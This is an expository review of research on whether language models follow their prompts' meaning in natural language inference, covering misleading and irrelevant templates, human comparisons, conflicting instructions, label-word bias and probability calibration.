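Chen and colleagues' three prompts all asked for the same judgement, so a good reader would answer all three alike. If a prompt asks for something else, a good reader's answers should change. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave language models instructions for the wrong task, or an irrelevant remark in place of an instruction, and measured how well the models still did NLI.

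### Five kinds of template

Webson and Pavlick wrote just over 30 templates in five categories:

| Category | Number | Added text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | Describes NLI to a newcomer | PREMISE Are we justified in saying that "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Moderately misleading | 5 | Asks for a related task | PREMISE Can that be paraphrased as: "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Extremely misleading | 5 | Asks for an unrelated task | PREMISE Is this grammatically correct? HYPOTHESIS |
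| Irrelevant | 5 | Makes an unrelated remark | PREMISE Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Null | 2, plus 4 for one model | None | PREMISE HYPOTHESIS |

They finished the templates before testing any of them, so unlike Chen and colleagues they did not select for good performance. Most tests used the 277 validation pairs of RTE, the two-label dataset, and rank scoring, with "yes" for entailment and "no" for everything else. (In a separate experiment they varied the label words, which affected accuracy more than the templates did.)

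Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT (a small model that fills in blanks), T5 (a Google model without instruction tuning) and T0 on 4 to 256 labelled pairs, updating the models' weights. Each pair was set inside the template under test. For the versions with 11 billion parameters, they used only 16 pairs to save computing time. They did not train GPT-3, but put up to 16 solved pairs in its prompt, with a new selection for each test pair.

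The table gives the largest models' median accuracy with 16 examples. T0++ is a version of T0 whose instruction tuning covered more datasets, but still no NLI datasets.

| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | below 50 |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.8 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 55.6 |
| T0, 11 billion | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 69.9 |
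| T0++, 11 billion | 83.2 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

T0 and T0++ performed about as well with an irrelevant remark, such as one about zoning or fish stock, as with a proper instruction. After training on 32 pairs, ALBERT scored slightly higher with the irrelevant remarks than with the instructions (72.9% against 70.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Misleading templates lowered most models' scores by a few points, and models differed in which of the two kinds of misleading template hurt them more. Only the null templates clearly hurt performance for nearly every model.

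The evidence for GPT-3 is more limited. Webson and Pavlick ran each template only once because of the cost, so they were comparing ten scores with five. With so few scores, a four-point gap between the medians could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Their claim that there is no practical difference between the two categories therefore seems a little strong for GPT-3.

A model trained on labelled examples can work out the task from the labels and learn to ignore an instruction that is the same in every example. Equal scores after such training are good evidence that a clear instruction didn't help the models learn faster, which is the claim Webson and Pavlick set out to test. They are weaker evidence that the models could not have interpreted the instruction.

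### T0++ and the question about grammar

Zero-shot tests avoid that problem, but most of the models barely beat chance without examples. GPT-3 reached its published RTE score only with the exact prompt from its developers' paper, and it performed at chance level with every other prompt, including the instructive ones. That leaves only the T0 family for a zero-shot comparison, so the figures below are for T0++, calculated from the scores of the individual templates.

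| Category | Mean accuracy | Worst template | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 82.4 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Moderately misleading | 73.1 | 69.7 | 76.2 |
| Extremely misleading | 63.5 | 48.4 | 77.6 |
| Irrelevant | 57.7 | 48.0 | 72.2 |

(For the null templates, Webson and Pavlick list 64.3% and 60.3%, exactly the scores they list for the smallest T0, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

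In the study's most striking result, T0++ scored 77.6% on RTE when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct. The sentences in RTE are all grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%, the share of entailments in the set. T0++ must have been doing something close to NLI instead. With the proper instruction "Are we justified in saying", it scored 77.3%, one fewer correct answer out of 277.

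However, this comparison is between the best of five extremely misleading templates and the worst of ten instructive ones. On average, the extremely misleading templates scored 19 points lower than the instructive ones, and the irrelevant templates scored 25 points lower. T0++ was the only model in the study that did significantly better with the instructive templates than with each of the other categories. Webson and Pavlick count this in its favour, but they still find individual cases alarming, because nobody who understood a question about grammar would give answers that fit NLI so well.

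The low accuracy on RTE cannot show whether T0++ followed the misleading instructions. With the question "Is this French?", it scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% that always answering "no" would give, so it may have correctly answered that the text was not French. But it also scored 48.0% after the remark about fish stock, which contained no instruction to follow, so it may have answered "no" to nearly everything whenever the prompt was confusing.

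### From good scores to a lack of understanding

Webson and Pavlick's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who understand instructions do better at NLI when an instruction describes NLI than when it misleads them, when it is irrelevant, or when there is none.
2. A model that understood instructions as people do would show the same pattern.
3. Nearly all the models do about as well with some category of bad template as with good ones.
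4. So these models probably do not understand instructions as people do.

They state the conclusion as serious doubt rather than proof. They also treat the pattern in step 2 as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, so T0++ showing the pattern doesn't establish that it understands its instructions.

Step 2 can fail in two ways, and the paper discusses both. First, a model might understand the instruction perfectly but be so bad at NLI that its scores stay the same whatever instruction it gets. The paper accepts this explanation for the models that score near chance without examples, so it relies mainly on the results with examples, where accuracy is well above chance.

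A subtler version of the competence worry is that the models may pick up superficial cues, such as shared words, instead of reasoning about entailment. If so, the meaning of an NLI instruction would have no such reasoning to influence. Webson and Pavlick reply that in preliminary tests their models did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed to catch such shortcuts. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) weakens that reply by reporting that prompt-based models trained on a few examples exploited superficial cues on MNLI, SNLI and HANS, and often did little better than chance on pairs without the cues.

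The other interpretation is a lack of compliance, meaning that a model might understand the instruction but ignore it. Webson and Pavlick respond that a model ignoring the added text would do equally well with every category of template, but models did far worse with null templates. Cues in the examples can't explain the differences between templates either, because the models within each run trained on the same pairs.

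This shows that the added text mattered, but the effect may have come from its punctuation rather than its words. Both the instructive and the irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and follow it with a question mark. When Webson and Pavlick removed this punctuation from the irrelevant templates, ALBERT and T0 became considerably less accurate. Removing it from the instructive templates made no significant difference. A model might therefore ignore the sentence about zoning and use the punctuation as a cue to judge the hypothesis. Punctuation can't be the whole explanation, though, because T5 did no worse with the irrelevant templates after the marks were removed.

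Step 1 is a claim about people, and in 2021 it was an assumption.

### The same instructions given to people

Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. They edited 22 of the earlier templates for clarity, for example changing "Is this grammatically correct?" to a question about "the next sentence". They then filled 12 templates (five instructive, five irrelevant and two null) with 12 sentence pairs each, and ten misleading templates with five pairs each, for a total of 194 items.

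For the misleading templates, they chose pairs by hand so that obeying the instruction and doing NLI would give opposite answers. In one pair, the premise is that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is a buck. The instruction asks whether the two texts share a lot of similar words. They do, so someone who obeys it answers "yes", while someone doing NLI answers "no". For the instruction about paraphrase, they chose a hypothesis that followed from the premise but concerned a side issue, so the obedient answer was "no" and the NLI answer was "yes". A single answer therefore shows which task the person did, provided that the person can do both.

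The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each first answered one test item, then four control items that checked whether they could do NLI and the other tasks. Webson and colleagues collected 597 responses and excluded 93 from people who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds. This left 504 responses, fewer than three per item.

They gave the same items to T0++, Flan-T5 (an instruction-tuned T5 that, unlike T0++, was trained on NLI), gpt-3.5-turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The figures are median accuracies per template, always measured against the NLI answer. A low score with misleading instructions therefore means that the model followed them more often.

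| | People | GPT-4 | gpt-3.5-turbo | T0++ | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 78 | 92 | 83 | 83 | 92 |
| Misleading | 27 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

People mostly did what the instruction asked, and GPT-4 did so at close to the same rate. The three other models mostly did NLI instead, Flan-T5 most of all. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better tuning data or learning from human feedback may explain GPT-4's result, but OpenAI has published too little about how it built the model to say which.

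People unexpectedly still did NLI when the instructions were replaced with irrelevant remarks or removed entirely. Their median accuracy was between 73% and 76% in both conditions, only slightly below their score with proper instructions. T0++, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored similarly, between 67% and 79%. When people see a passage, an odd remark about zoning, a second sentence and two buttons marked "Yes" and "No", they apparently conclude that they should judge whether the second sentence is true given the passage.

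Step 1 of the argument therefore holds for misleading prompts but not for irrelevant ones. Webson and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original study, withdrew the argument based on irrelevant prompts but kept the one based on misleading prompts. They think that doing NLI after an irrelevant remark is more likely a sensible guess than a fault.

Flan-T5 only partly fits this explanation. Its median was between 50% and 54% in both of those conditions, although it did NLI more than any other model when instructed to do something else. If a habit from training were the only cause, Flan-T5 should also have done NLI after a remark about zoning.

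These comparisons use only five items per misleading template, so one changed answer moves a model's score on that template by 20 percentage points. GPT-4's scores also varied widely around their median of 30%. When the question was whether the two texts had the same meaning, GPT-4 and T0++ gave the NLI answer on all five items, while people gave it on none.

For most of the misleading templates, a model that followed the instruction would give the same answer on every item. A model biased toward "yes" would therefore seem to follow the question about grammar perfectly and the one about paraphrase not at all. Because the answer that followed the instruction varied across templates, this kind of bias affects the median score somewhat less, but the score on any single template is a poor guide to whether the model was following the instruction.

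The human results also have weaknesses. Many Mechanical Turk workers have taken part in language research before, and some may have recognised the task. In a pilot, 29 newcomers to such research followed misleading instructions more strictly than an unfiltered group of 67. That would make the contrast with the models larger, but it could also mean that NLI is a "default" mainly for people who have seen it before. Webson and colleagues found the pilot inconclusive and kept all participants. They add that NLI may be a more natural default than most tasks, and they cite an arithmetic test in which irrelevant and misleading prompts did badly.

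Another pilot gave university students 32 items in a row under a single instruction. One student, who was told to judge paraphrases but was shown the NLI answer after each item, soon worked out the real task. This supports the suspicion that labelled examples can override an instruction for people as well as for models. Some students with the grammar instruction received no feedback and grew uneasy when sentence after sentence had no errors. One wrote, "I thought that maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". T0++ seemed to do something similar with the same question, but it received only one pair at a time, so it had no run of error-free sentences to prompt this.

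### Instructions that go against the usual task

All the models in these experiments are old, and early evidence on whether larger models would do better was discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2023) tested OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on negated prompts for nine tasks. The models did worse as they got larger, and far worse than people.

Farajidizaji and Raina's July 2026 study, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found evidence to the contrary. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on three familiar tasks, none of which was NLI. They gave the models each question twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to pick a wrong option for multiple-choice questions, give the opposite of the true sentiment for reviews and news, and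 return twice the answer for arithmetic.

Their main measure, the instruction-following failure rate, deals with the competence objection directly. It counts only the questions that a model gets right under the ordinary instruction:

failure rate = questions with the ordinary correct answer under both instructions ÷ questions with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction

The table gives this rate in per cent for four of their nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

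| Dataset | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading questions) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest model answered 70% of the reading questions correctly, and when told to choose a wrong option on those questions, it still chose the right one nearly every time. The largest model almost never did this. Models from 2026 can therefore still show the behaviour that Webson and Pavlick described, but in this family it largely disappears by 27 billion parameters, a modest size by current standards. In arithmetic, however, the largest model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model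 did.

The 25.1% for reading questions could reflect random guessing as easily as partly following the instruction, since a model choosing at random among four options would pick the correct one a quarter of the time. In arithmetic, a response that is neither the answer nor its double does not count as a failure, which may make the small models look better than they are. The smallest solved only about 16 of the 180 MultiArith problems in the first place.

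The wording of the conflicting instruction strongly affected results for models of intermediate size. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, which implies a gap of more than 80 points between the best and the worst. One wording got the model to reverse its answers almost every time, while another hardly ever did.

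Farajidizaji and Raina tested one model family, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, and their instructions are more explicit than the earlier ones. "Intentionally select an incorrect option" makes it clear that the task is unusual, while "Is this a sports news?" between two sentences does not. Larger current models would probably also obey the misleading NLI templates more often than T0++ did, but this is an extrapolation from Farajidizaji and Raina's results.

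The small models may fail because instructions in tuning data nearly always call for correct answers and rarely for deliberately wrong ones. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against training habits, offers this explanation, but Farajidizaji and Raina did not test causes.

### Too much sensitivity and too little

A model can be too sensitive to prompts, changing its answers when only the wording changes, or not sensitive enough, giving the same answers when the request itself changes. Webson and Pavlick found signs of both. They describe models as overly sensitive to label words that mean the same thing, and they call T0 "somewhat too robust" in its response to bad instructions.

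T0++ can be sensitive to an instruction's wording yet insensitive to the task it describes. On 277 premise-hypothesis pairs, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% across ten instructive templates, although all ten ask more or less for NLI. When the instruction asked about grammar instead, accuracy on the same pairs was still 78%.

It is not always obvious which changes of wording should matter. The 11-billion-parameter version of T0 scored 81% when asked whether the hypothesis "is true" but only 70% when asked whether it is "guaranteed true". A careful person might also answer these differently, since a guarantee is a higher standard. But the model also scored 81% with a template that used "definitely correct", so strictness explains only part of the gap. Webson and Pavlick had mixed strict and loose wordings to study this, but dropped the question after finding that models could not distinguish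 much more obvious differences.

Prompt sensitivity is usually measured as the spread of accuracy across several reasonable prompts. This measure detects when a model's accuracy depends on wording, but not when the model ignores the instructions. A model that did NLI whatever the prompt asked would have no spread and would look robust. To detect this fault, an experiment needs prompts that ask for a different task and test items on which the two tasks have different answers.

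In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether six leading models of the time stayed steady under harmless edits to programming tasks and adapted, or refused, when an edit changed the meaning. The models often ignored both kinds of edit. Even when 90% of a prompt was deleted, their programs still passed the original tests in 85% of cases.

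## The choice of label words

Webson and Pavlick also tried label words other than "yes" and "no", and these changed accuracy on RTE much more than a misleading or irrelevant instruction had.

### Thirteen pairs of answer words

They chose 13 pairs in four categories. The first word of each pair stands for entailment.

| Category | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | yes, no |
| Similar in meaning | true, false; positive, negative; right, wrong; correct, incorrect; agree, disagree; good, bad |
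| Arbitrary | B, C; cat, dog; she, he |
| Reversed | no, yes; false, true; negative, positive |

When trained on a few labelled pairs, ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0 both learned fastest with "yes" and "no" as labels, more slowly with words of similar meaning, and far more slowly with arbitrary or reversed words. After 32 examples with the template "Are we justified in saying that", ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the two words reversed. By comparison, its medians for the five categories of template differed by less than 10 points after 32 examples.

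The answer words could outweigh the instruction. T0 often did much better with a template about whether the paragraph starts with "the", answered "yes" or "no", than with one about whether the hypothesis is true, answered "cat" or "dog". Even with a proper instruction and 64 examples, models had trouble reaching 60% with many of the arbitrary pairs of answer words. Webson and Pavlick mention a psychology experiment in which adults learned, without verbal instructions, to match the larger of two quantities to a star and the smaller to a diamond, reaching 60% within 18 trials. The comparison is loose, since seeing which quantity is larger is much easier than judging entailment.

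Slow learning with reversed words is reasonable. If the template asks whether a passage justifies the hypothesis, and it does, "no" is the wrong answer, so a model that is slow to learn it is responding to the word's meaning. Webson and Pavlick count this as a good sign. Slow learning with arbitrary words is harder to justify. The model has to learn from the examples that "cat" means entailment, which should take a few examples but perhaps not 64. Results did not differ consistently between arbitrary words that were similar ("cat" and "dog"), unrelated ("cake" and "piano") or very common ("the" and "a").

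The gap between "yes" and "no" and pairs such as "agree" and "disagree" is harder to defend. Anyone who knows that "yes" is right for a pair of sentences also knows, without seeing examples, that "agree" fits better than "disagree". Yet the gap between the two categories closed only when the models had 256 examples. Grammar is unlikely to explain this, because "agree" and "disagree" are both ungrammatical answers to "Are we justified in saying", and rank scoring compares only those two words. Wei and colleagues had listed the permitted answers in their prompts to improve scoring, but adding "True or false?" to the template often lowered accuracy.

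The neutral label has no obvious answer word. For the three-label datasets, Webson and Pavlick tried "maybe", "sometimes", "perhaps", "possibly", "neither" and "unclear", and kept "unclear" because it worked best.

### Common words and divided synonyms

A model may be biased towards one label word before it is given any premise. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed this with GPT-3 on a dataset of 14 equally frequent encyclopedia topics. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it predicted each label word correlated with the word's frequency on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

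To measure such a bias directly, they replaced the test text with a placeholder such as "N/A". Given a film review prompt with one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 should then have assigned each answer a probability of 50%, but it assigned "Positive" 61.8%. In another of their review prompts, GPT-3 answered "Positive" far too often, although its probabilities separated good reviews from bad ones well. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%.

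The second mechanism, which Wei and colleagues described, is that words with the same meaning split the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition* and gave the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water. The best option on the list is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives more probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, and this lowers the probability of the right answer. Capitalization can also matter. Webson and Pavlick found that, for the same RTE pair, GPT-3 often ranked "yes" above "no" but "No" above "Yes".

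The amount of competition is the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms, added up over the labels:

competition = Σ [P(all words for the label | prompt) − P(the label word | prompt)]

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), which gives this formula, also explains when competition is harmless. If the total probability of unlisted words is smaller than the gap between the two most likely listed words, redistributing it could not change the answer.

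This example reuses the premise that two dogs are running through a field, with the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick. The correct label is neutral, and the permitted answers are "yes", "maybe" and "no". The probabilities below are invented.

| | "yes" | "maybe" | "no" | Other words for neutral | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the puppies pair | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
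| Same prompt with empty slots | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Rank scoring wrongly returns "yes", and both mechanisms contribute to the error. In the second row, "yes" has nine times the probability of "maybe" although there is nothing to judge. In the first row, the probability of a neutral answer is split between "maybe" and synonyms such as "possibly" and "perhaps". Together these words have a probability of 0.42, more than "yes". The competition is 0.26, assuming "yes" and "no" have no synonyms here, and 0.34 of the probability lies outside the three listed words. Since "yes" leads "maybe" by only 0.20, competition can decide the answer.

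### Dividing by the prior

Zhao and colleagues and Holtzman and colleagues arrived at similar corrections. They divide each word's probability by the probability it has when the prompt contains no test item, known as its prior:

corrected score = P(word | prompt with the pair) ÷ P(word | prompt without it)

For the prior, Zhao and colleagues fill the slot with "N/A", a mask symbol or nothing, and average the three results. Holtzman and colleagues instead use a short piece of text typical of the task, usually the last words of the prompt. Here is the correction for the puppies and for an entailment, the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors:

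| Hypothesis | Word | With the pair | Prior | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppies (neutral) | yes | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| | maybe | 0.16 | 0.05 | 3.20 |
| | no | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Animals (entailment) | yes | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.78 |
| | maybe | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| | no | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The first answer flips from "yes" to "maybe", and the second stays "yes". Both are now correct.

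The division also corrects for synonyms, provided that each one takes about the same share of its label's probability each time. In the example, "maybe" has 38% of the neutral probability both with the puppies pair and with empty slots, so the share cancels out. Dividing the totals for all the neutral words, 0.42 by 0.13, gives 3.2, the same as for "maybe" alone. If the share for "perhaps" varied from premise to premise, it would not cancel out.

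When a prior is small, a slight change in its estimate can change the answer. If the estimate for "maybe" were 0.04 instead of 0.05, its corrected score for the animals would be 2.00, and the answer would become wrong. The choice of filler also affects results on real data. On film reviews with one example, Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" as the filler and to 79.4% with "the man." A string of random letters did almost as well as "the man."

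The correction also treats the classes as equally common, because dividing by the prior removes the effect of the probability the model gave each label in advance. That suits SNLI and MNLI but not CommitmentBank (CB), a small NLI dataset that both groups used, where the three labels make up 50%, 41% and 9% of the 56 validation pairs.

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 without examples:

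| Parameters | RTE, raw | RTE, corrected | CB, raw | CB, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 48.7 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 57.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 55.2 | 48.7 | 33.9 | 39.3 |
| 13 billion | 52.7 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 50.0 |
| 175 billion | 56.0 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 50.0 |

Six of the eight scores rose, but always giving the most common label would score 52.7% on RTE and 50% on CB, where one pair is worth 1.8 points. Only the largest model's RTE result is therefore clearly good. These models had little NLI ability for a correction to uncover, but they did have strong priors. When the researchers ignored the test pair and chose the word with the highest prior, all four sizes scored 8.9% on CB, the same as always giving its rarest label.

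With four examples in the prompt, the correction helped more on CB than on RTE. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on CB from 45.2% to 60.7% and reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 19.4 to 6.7 points. On RTE, the same model's accuracy rose only from 58.7% to 60.4%.

### Sixty-four sets of words for three labels

The most direct test on NLI comes from Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*. They took four words for each label:

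| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| yes | maybe | no |
| correct | unclear | incorrect |
| yeah | potentially | nope |
| follows | neutral | contradiction |

Taking one word from each column gives 64 label sets, including odd ones such as "yeah", "neutral" and "incorrect". These sets were combined with several questions, such as "does text 1 imply text 2?", and the answers of Flan-T5 large were rank-scored.

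They compared three ways of giving each label word a weight, by which they multiplied its probability. The simplest weight is one divided by the word's probability when the input is empty, as above. The second, prior matching, needs a collection of unlabelled test pairs. A program adjusts the weights until the average probability of each class over the collection equals its expected share, here one third:

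(1/N) × Σ [weight of class × P(its word | pair) ÷ weighted sum over all three words] = 1/3

The third uses the correct labels to find the weights that give the highest accuracy. It has no practical use, because anyone who has the labels doesn't need the model, but it shows the highest accuracy that weights of this kind can achieve. The table gives means and standard deviations across all combinations of question and label words.

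| Weights | SNLI | MNLI | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 ± 13.7 | 43.5 ± 11.3 | 86.0 ± 13.8 |
| From the empty input | 75.2 ± 10.4 | 66.1 ± 9.7 | 95.0 ± 1.8 |
| Prior matching | 78.5 ± 9.3 | 69.8 ± 9.7 | 96.0 ± 0.8 |
| Best possible | 79.4 ± 8.2 | 70.8 ± 8.6 | 96.1 ± 0.7 |

Without a correction, Flan-T5, which was trained on NLI, averaged 45% on SNLI, mainly because it gave too much probability to the words for entailment and contradiction and so chose neutral too rarely. Prior matching added 33 points without using any labelled data, so the uncorrected score badly underestimates what the model could do.

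The correction removed nearly all of the spread for Amazon reviews. For SNLI it removed about a third and for MNLI less than that, and even the best possible weights left a spread of more than 8 points. The remaining spread cannot come from a constant preference for certain words, because the weights remove any such preference.

Some of the variation in performance between prompts probably comes from the questions rather than the label words. Liusie and colleagues list "are the texts related?" and "are the texts consistent?" among their NLI prompts, and these are not really questions about entailment. A neutral hypothesis is consistent with its premise, so a careful reader would answer "yes" to the second question even though the pair's label is neutral. The published averages pool questions with label words, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

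The gains were also much smaller for weaker models. Prior matching raised the smaller Flan-T5 base from 37.4% to 44.7% on SNLI. For Llama-2-chat with 7 billion parameters, even the best possible weights raised the average only from 35.1% to 42.8%. Before correction, Llama-2-chat's standard deviation was just 2.7 points, as expected of a model that was close to guessing with nearly every combination.

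### Arbitrary and flipped labels in larger models

Webson and Pavlick tried different answer words on fairly small models. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether the effect of label words depends on model size. They put solved examples in the prompt without training the model further, and either swapped the labels in those examples or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar".

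In the swapped-label experiment, answers were still marked against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples scores below 50%. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, and accuracy was averaged over several tasks, including RTE. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been about 10%. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell no lower than chance. The swapped examples could stop these models from using the labels' usual meanings but did not make them adopt the opposite ones.

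"Foo" and "Bar" were easier because they have no meaning to overcome. On RTE with eight examples per class, code-davinci-001 scored around chance, while code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 models, scored above 80%. Among Google's PaLM models, the one with 62 billion parameters scored at chance and the one with 540 billion scored well above it. Replacing "Foo" and "Bar" with numbers, letters, fruit or ordinary label words made no consistent difference to code-davinci-002's performance. By 2022, then, a large model could learn arbitrary labels from 16 examples, so the slow learning that Webson and Pavlick saw with "cat" and "dog" does not apply to all language models.

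Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But with swapped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, whereas PaLM went as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of label words more than its ability to learn new meanings. They left RTE out of this comparison because the prompts were too long, so applying the conclusion to NLI is an extrapolation.

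Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most tasks when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar" and the prompt gave only one example per class, perhaps because it answered with some other word. Text-davinci-003 also answered with a word that wasn't one of the labels when it called film reviews "neutral".

Failing to follow swapped labels is a fault only if the prompt makes clear that the swap is deliberate, and these prompts did not explain it. Someone who reads 16 glowing reviews marked "negative" might decide that the labels had been mixed up by mistake and use the normal labels anyway.

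Smaller models still struggle to follow inverted labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters examples with inverted labels on eight classification tasks. None learned the inverted meanings, and their rate of overriding the usual ones was exactly zero. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones, so even models that can follow flipped labels may follow them less well.

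### Labels that come with definitions

In all these experiments, the model had to infer from examples what an unusual label meant, but a prompt can also explain it. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) gave every option both a label and a written definition, then changed one and kept the other. They mainly studied typed decision models, small models released in 2026 that write no text and only return a probability for each option. The results below are for ordinary language models, which they also rank-scored. These results pool RTE and CB with film reviews, so they don't measure NLI alone.

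| Model | Usual labels and definitions | Labels only | Letters and definitions | Labels on the wrong definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 75.5 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.6 | 73.6 | 66.2 | 45.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 83.3 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 52.9 |

When the prompt defined the labels, two of the three models lost few or no points with arbitrary labels, even without examples, while Llama lost 11. When the prompt paired one class's label with another's definition, all three models lost at least 30 points, scored against the definitions. Qwen followed the label most of the time. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that such a prompt could be considered underspecified, because a reader cannot tell whether the label or the definition is wrong.

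A negated question avoids that objection because it reverses the answers for an obvious reason. If a passage entails a hypothesis, the correct answer to "Is it false that [hypothesis]?" is "no". On seven sets of yes-or-no questions, one of them made from RTE, adding "Is it false that" lowered Qwen's accuracy from 69.2% to 27.8%. The model mostly answered as if the negation weren't there. A warning to pay attention to the wording raised accuracy to only 35.4%.

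The same researchers found that dividing by the prior can also sharply reduce accuracy. They tested it on an artificial set of customer service decisions whose rules appear only in the definitions. The correction raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 78.9% to 86.3% with ordinary labels, but it cut VON, a typed decision model that never receives the labels, from 85.2% to 50%, which is chance. Their empty prompt still contained the definitions, which were VON's only means of telling the options apart, so the division removed information along with the bias. An NLI prompt that defines its labels could have the same problem.

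Training a model with varied label wordings may help it handle some unfamiliar labels. According to *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), a model trained this way was more accurate with ordinary and borrowed words it had not seen before, but not with abbreviations or opaque codes, which are as arbitrary as "cat" and "dog".

Evidence on the strongest current models is thin. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) renamed the possible outcomes in probability problems, using ten sets of names that ranged from fruit to US states. Results stayed steady for GPT-4.1-mini, varied somewhat for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and varied a lot for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This fits the pattern by model size in the experiments with "Foo" and "Bar", but the paper renamed outcomes rather than answer labels, and none of the problems were NLI.

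Some recent NLI prompts avoid relying on a single answer word. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) gives each label a number and a definition. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the model answers A, B or C, and a program randomly assigns these letters to the labels for each premise-hypothesis pair. If the model tends to favor "A", the random assignment spreads the resulting errors over all three labels. These errors still lower accuracy, and an individual answer may still depend on which letter stands for which label.

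### Models that hide their probabilities

All the weighting methods need a number for every label word, so they are unavailable on a chat model that returns only text.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the prior | Yes | An empty or neutral prompt |
| Prior matching | Yes | Unlabelled pairs and the expected share of each label |
| Best possible weights | Yes | Labelled pairs |
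| Better label words, definitions or random letters | No | None |
| Asking again with other labels | No | A second answer for each pair |

Partial access may not be enough either. OpenAI at first let Webson and Pavlick see GPT-3's 99 most probable words, but later cut the list to five. In the invented example, "maybe" has a probability of only 0.05 with the empty prompt, so it could easily miss the top five, leaving no probability to divide by.

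One could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. For a word with a true probability of 0.05, 100 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.02, which is too coarse because a difference of 0.01 was enough to flip the answer about the animals. A thousand repetitions reduce the error to 0.007. Running that many is tolerable for a prior, which needs estimating once per prompt, but takes a lot of compute for every test pair. Counting the final answers on a balanced test set would show that a model says "maybe" too rarely, but not which of the other answers should have been "maybe".

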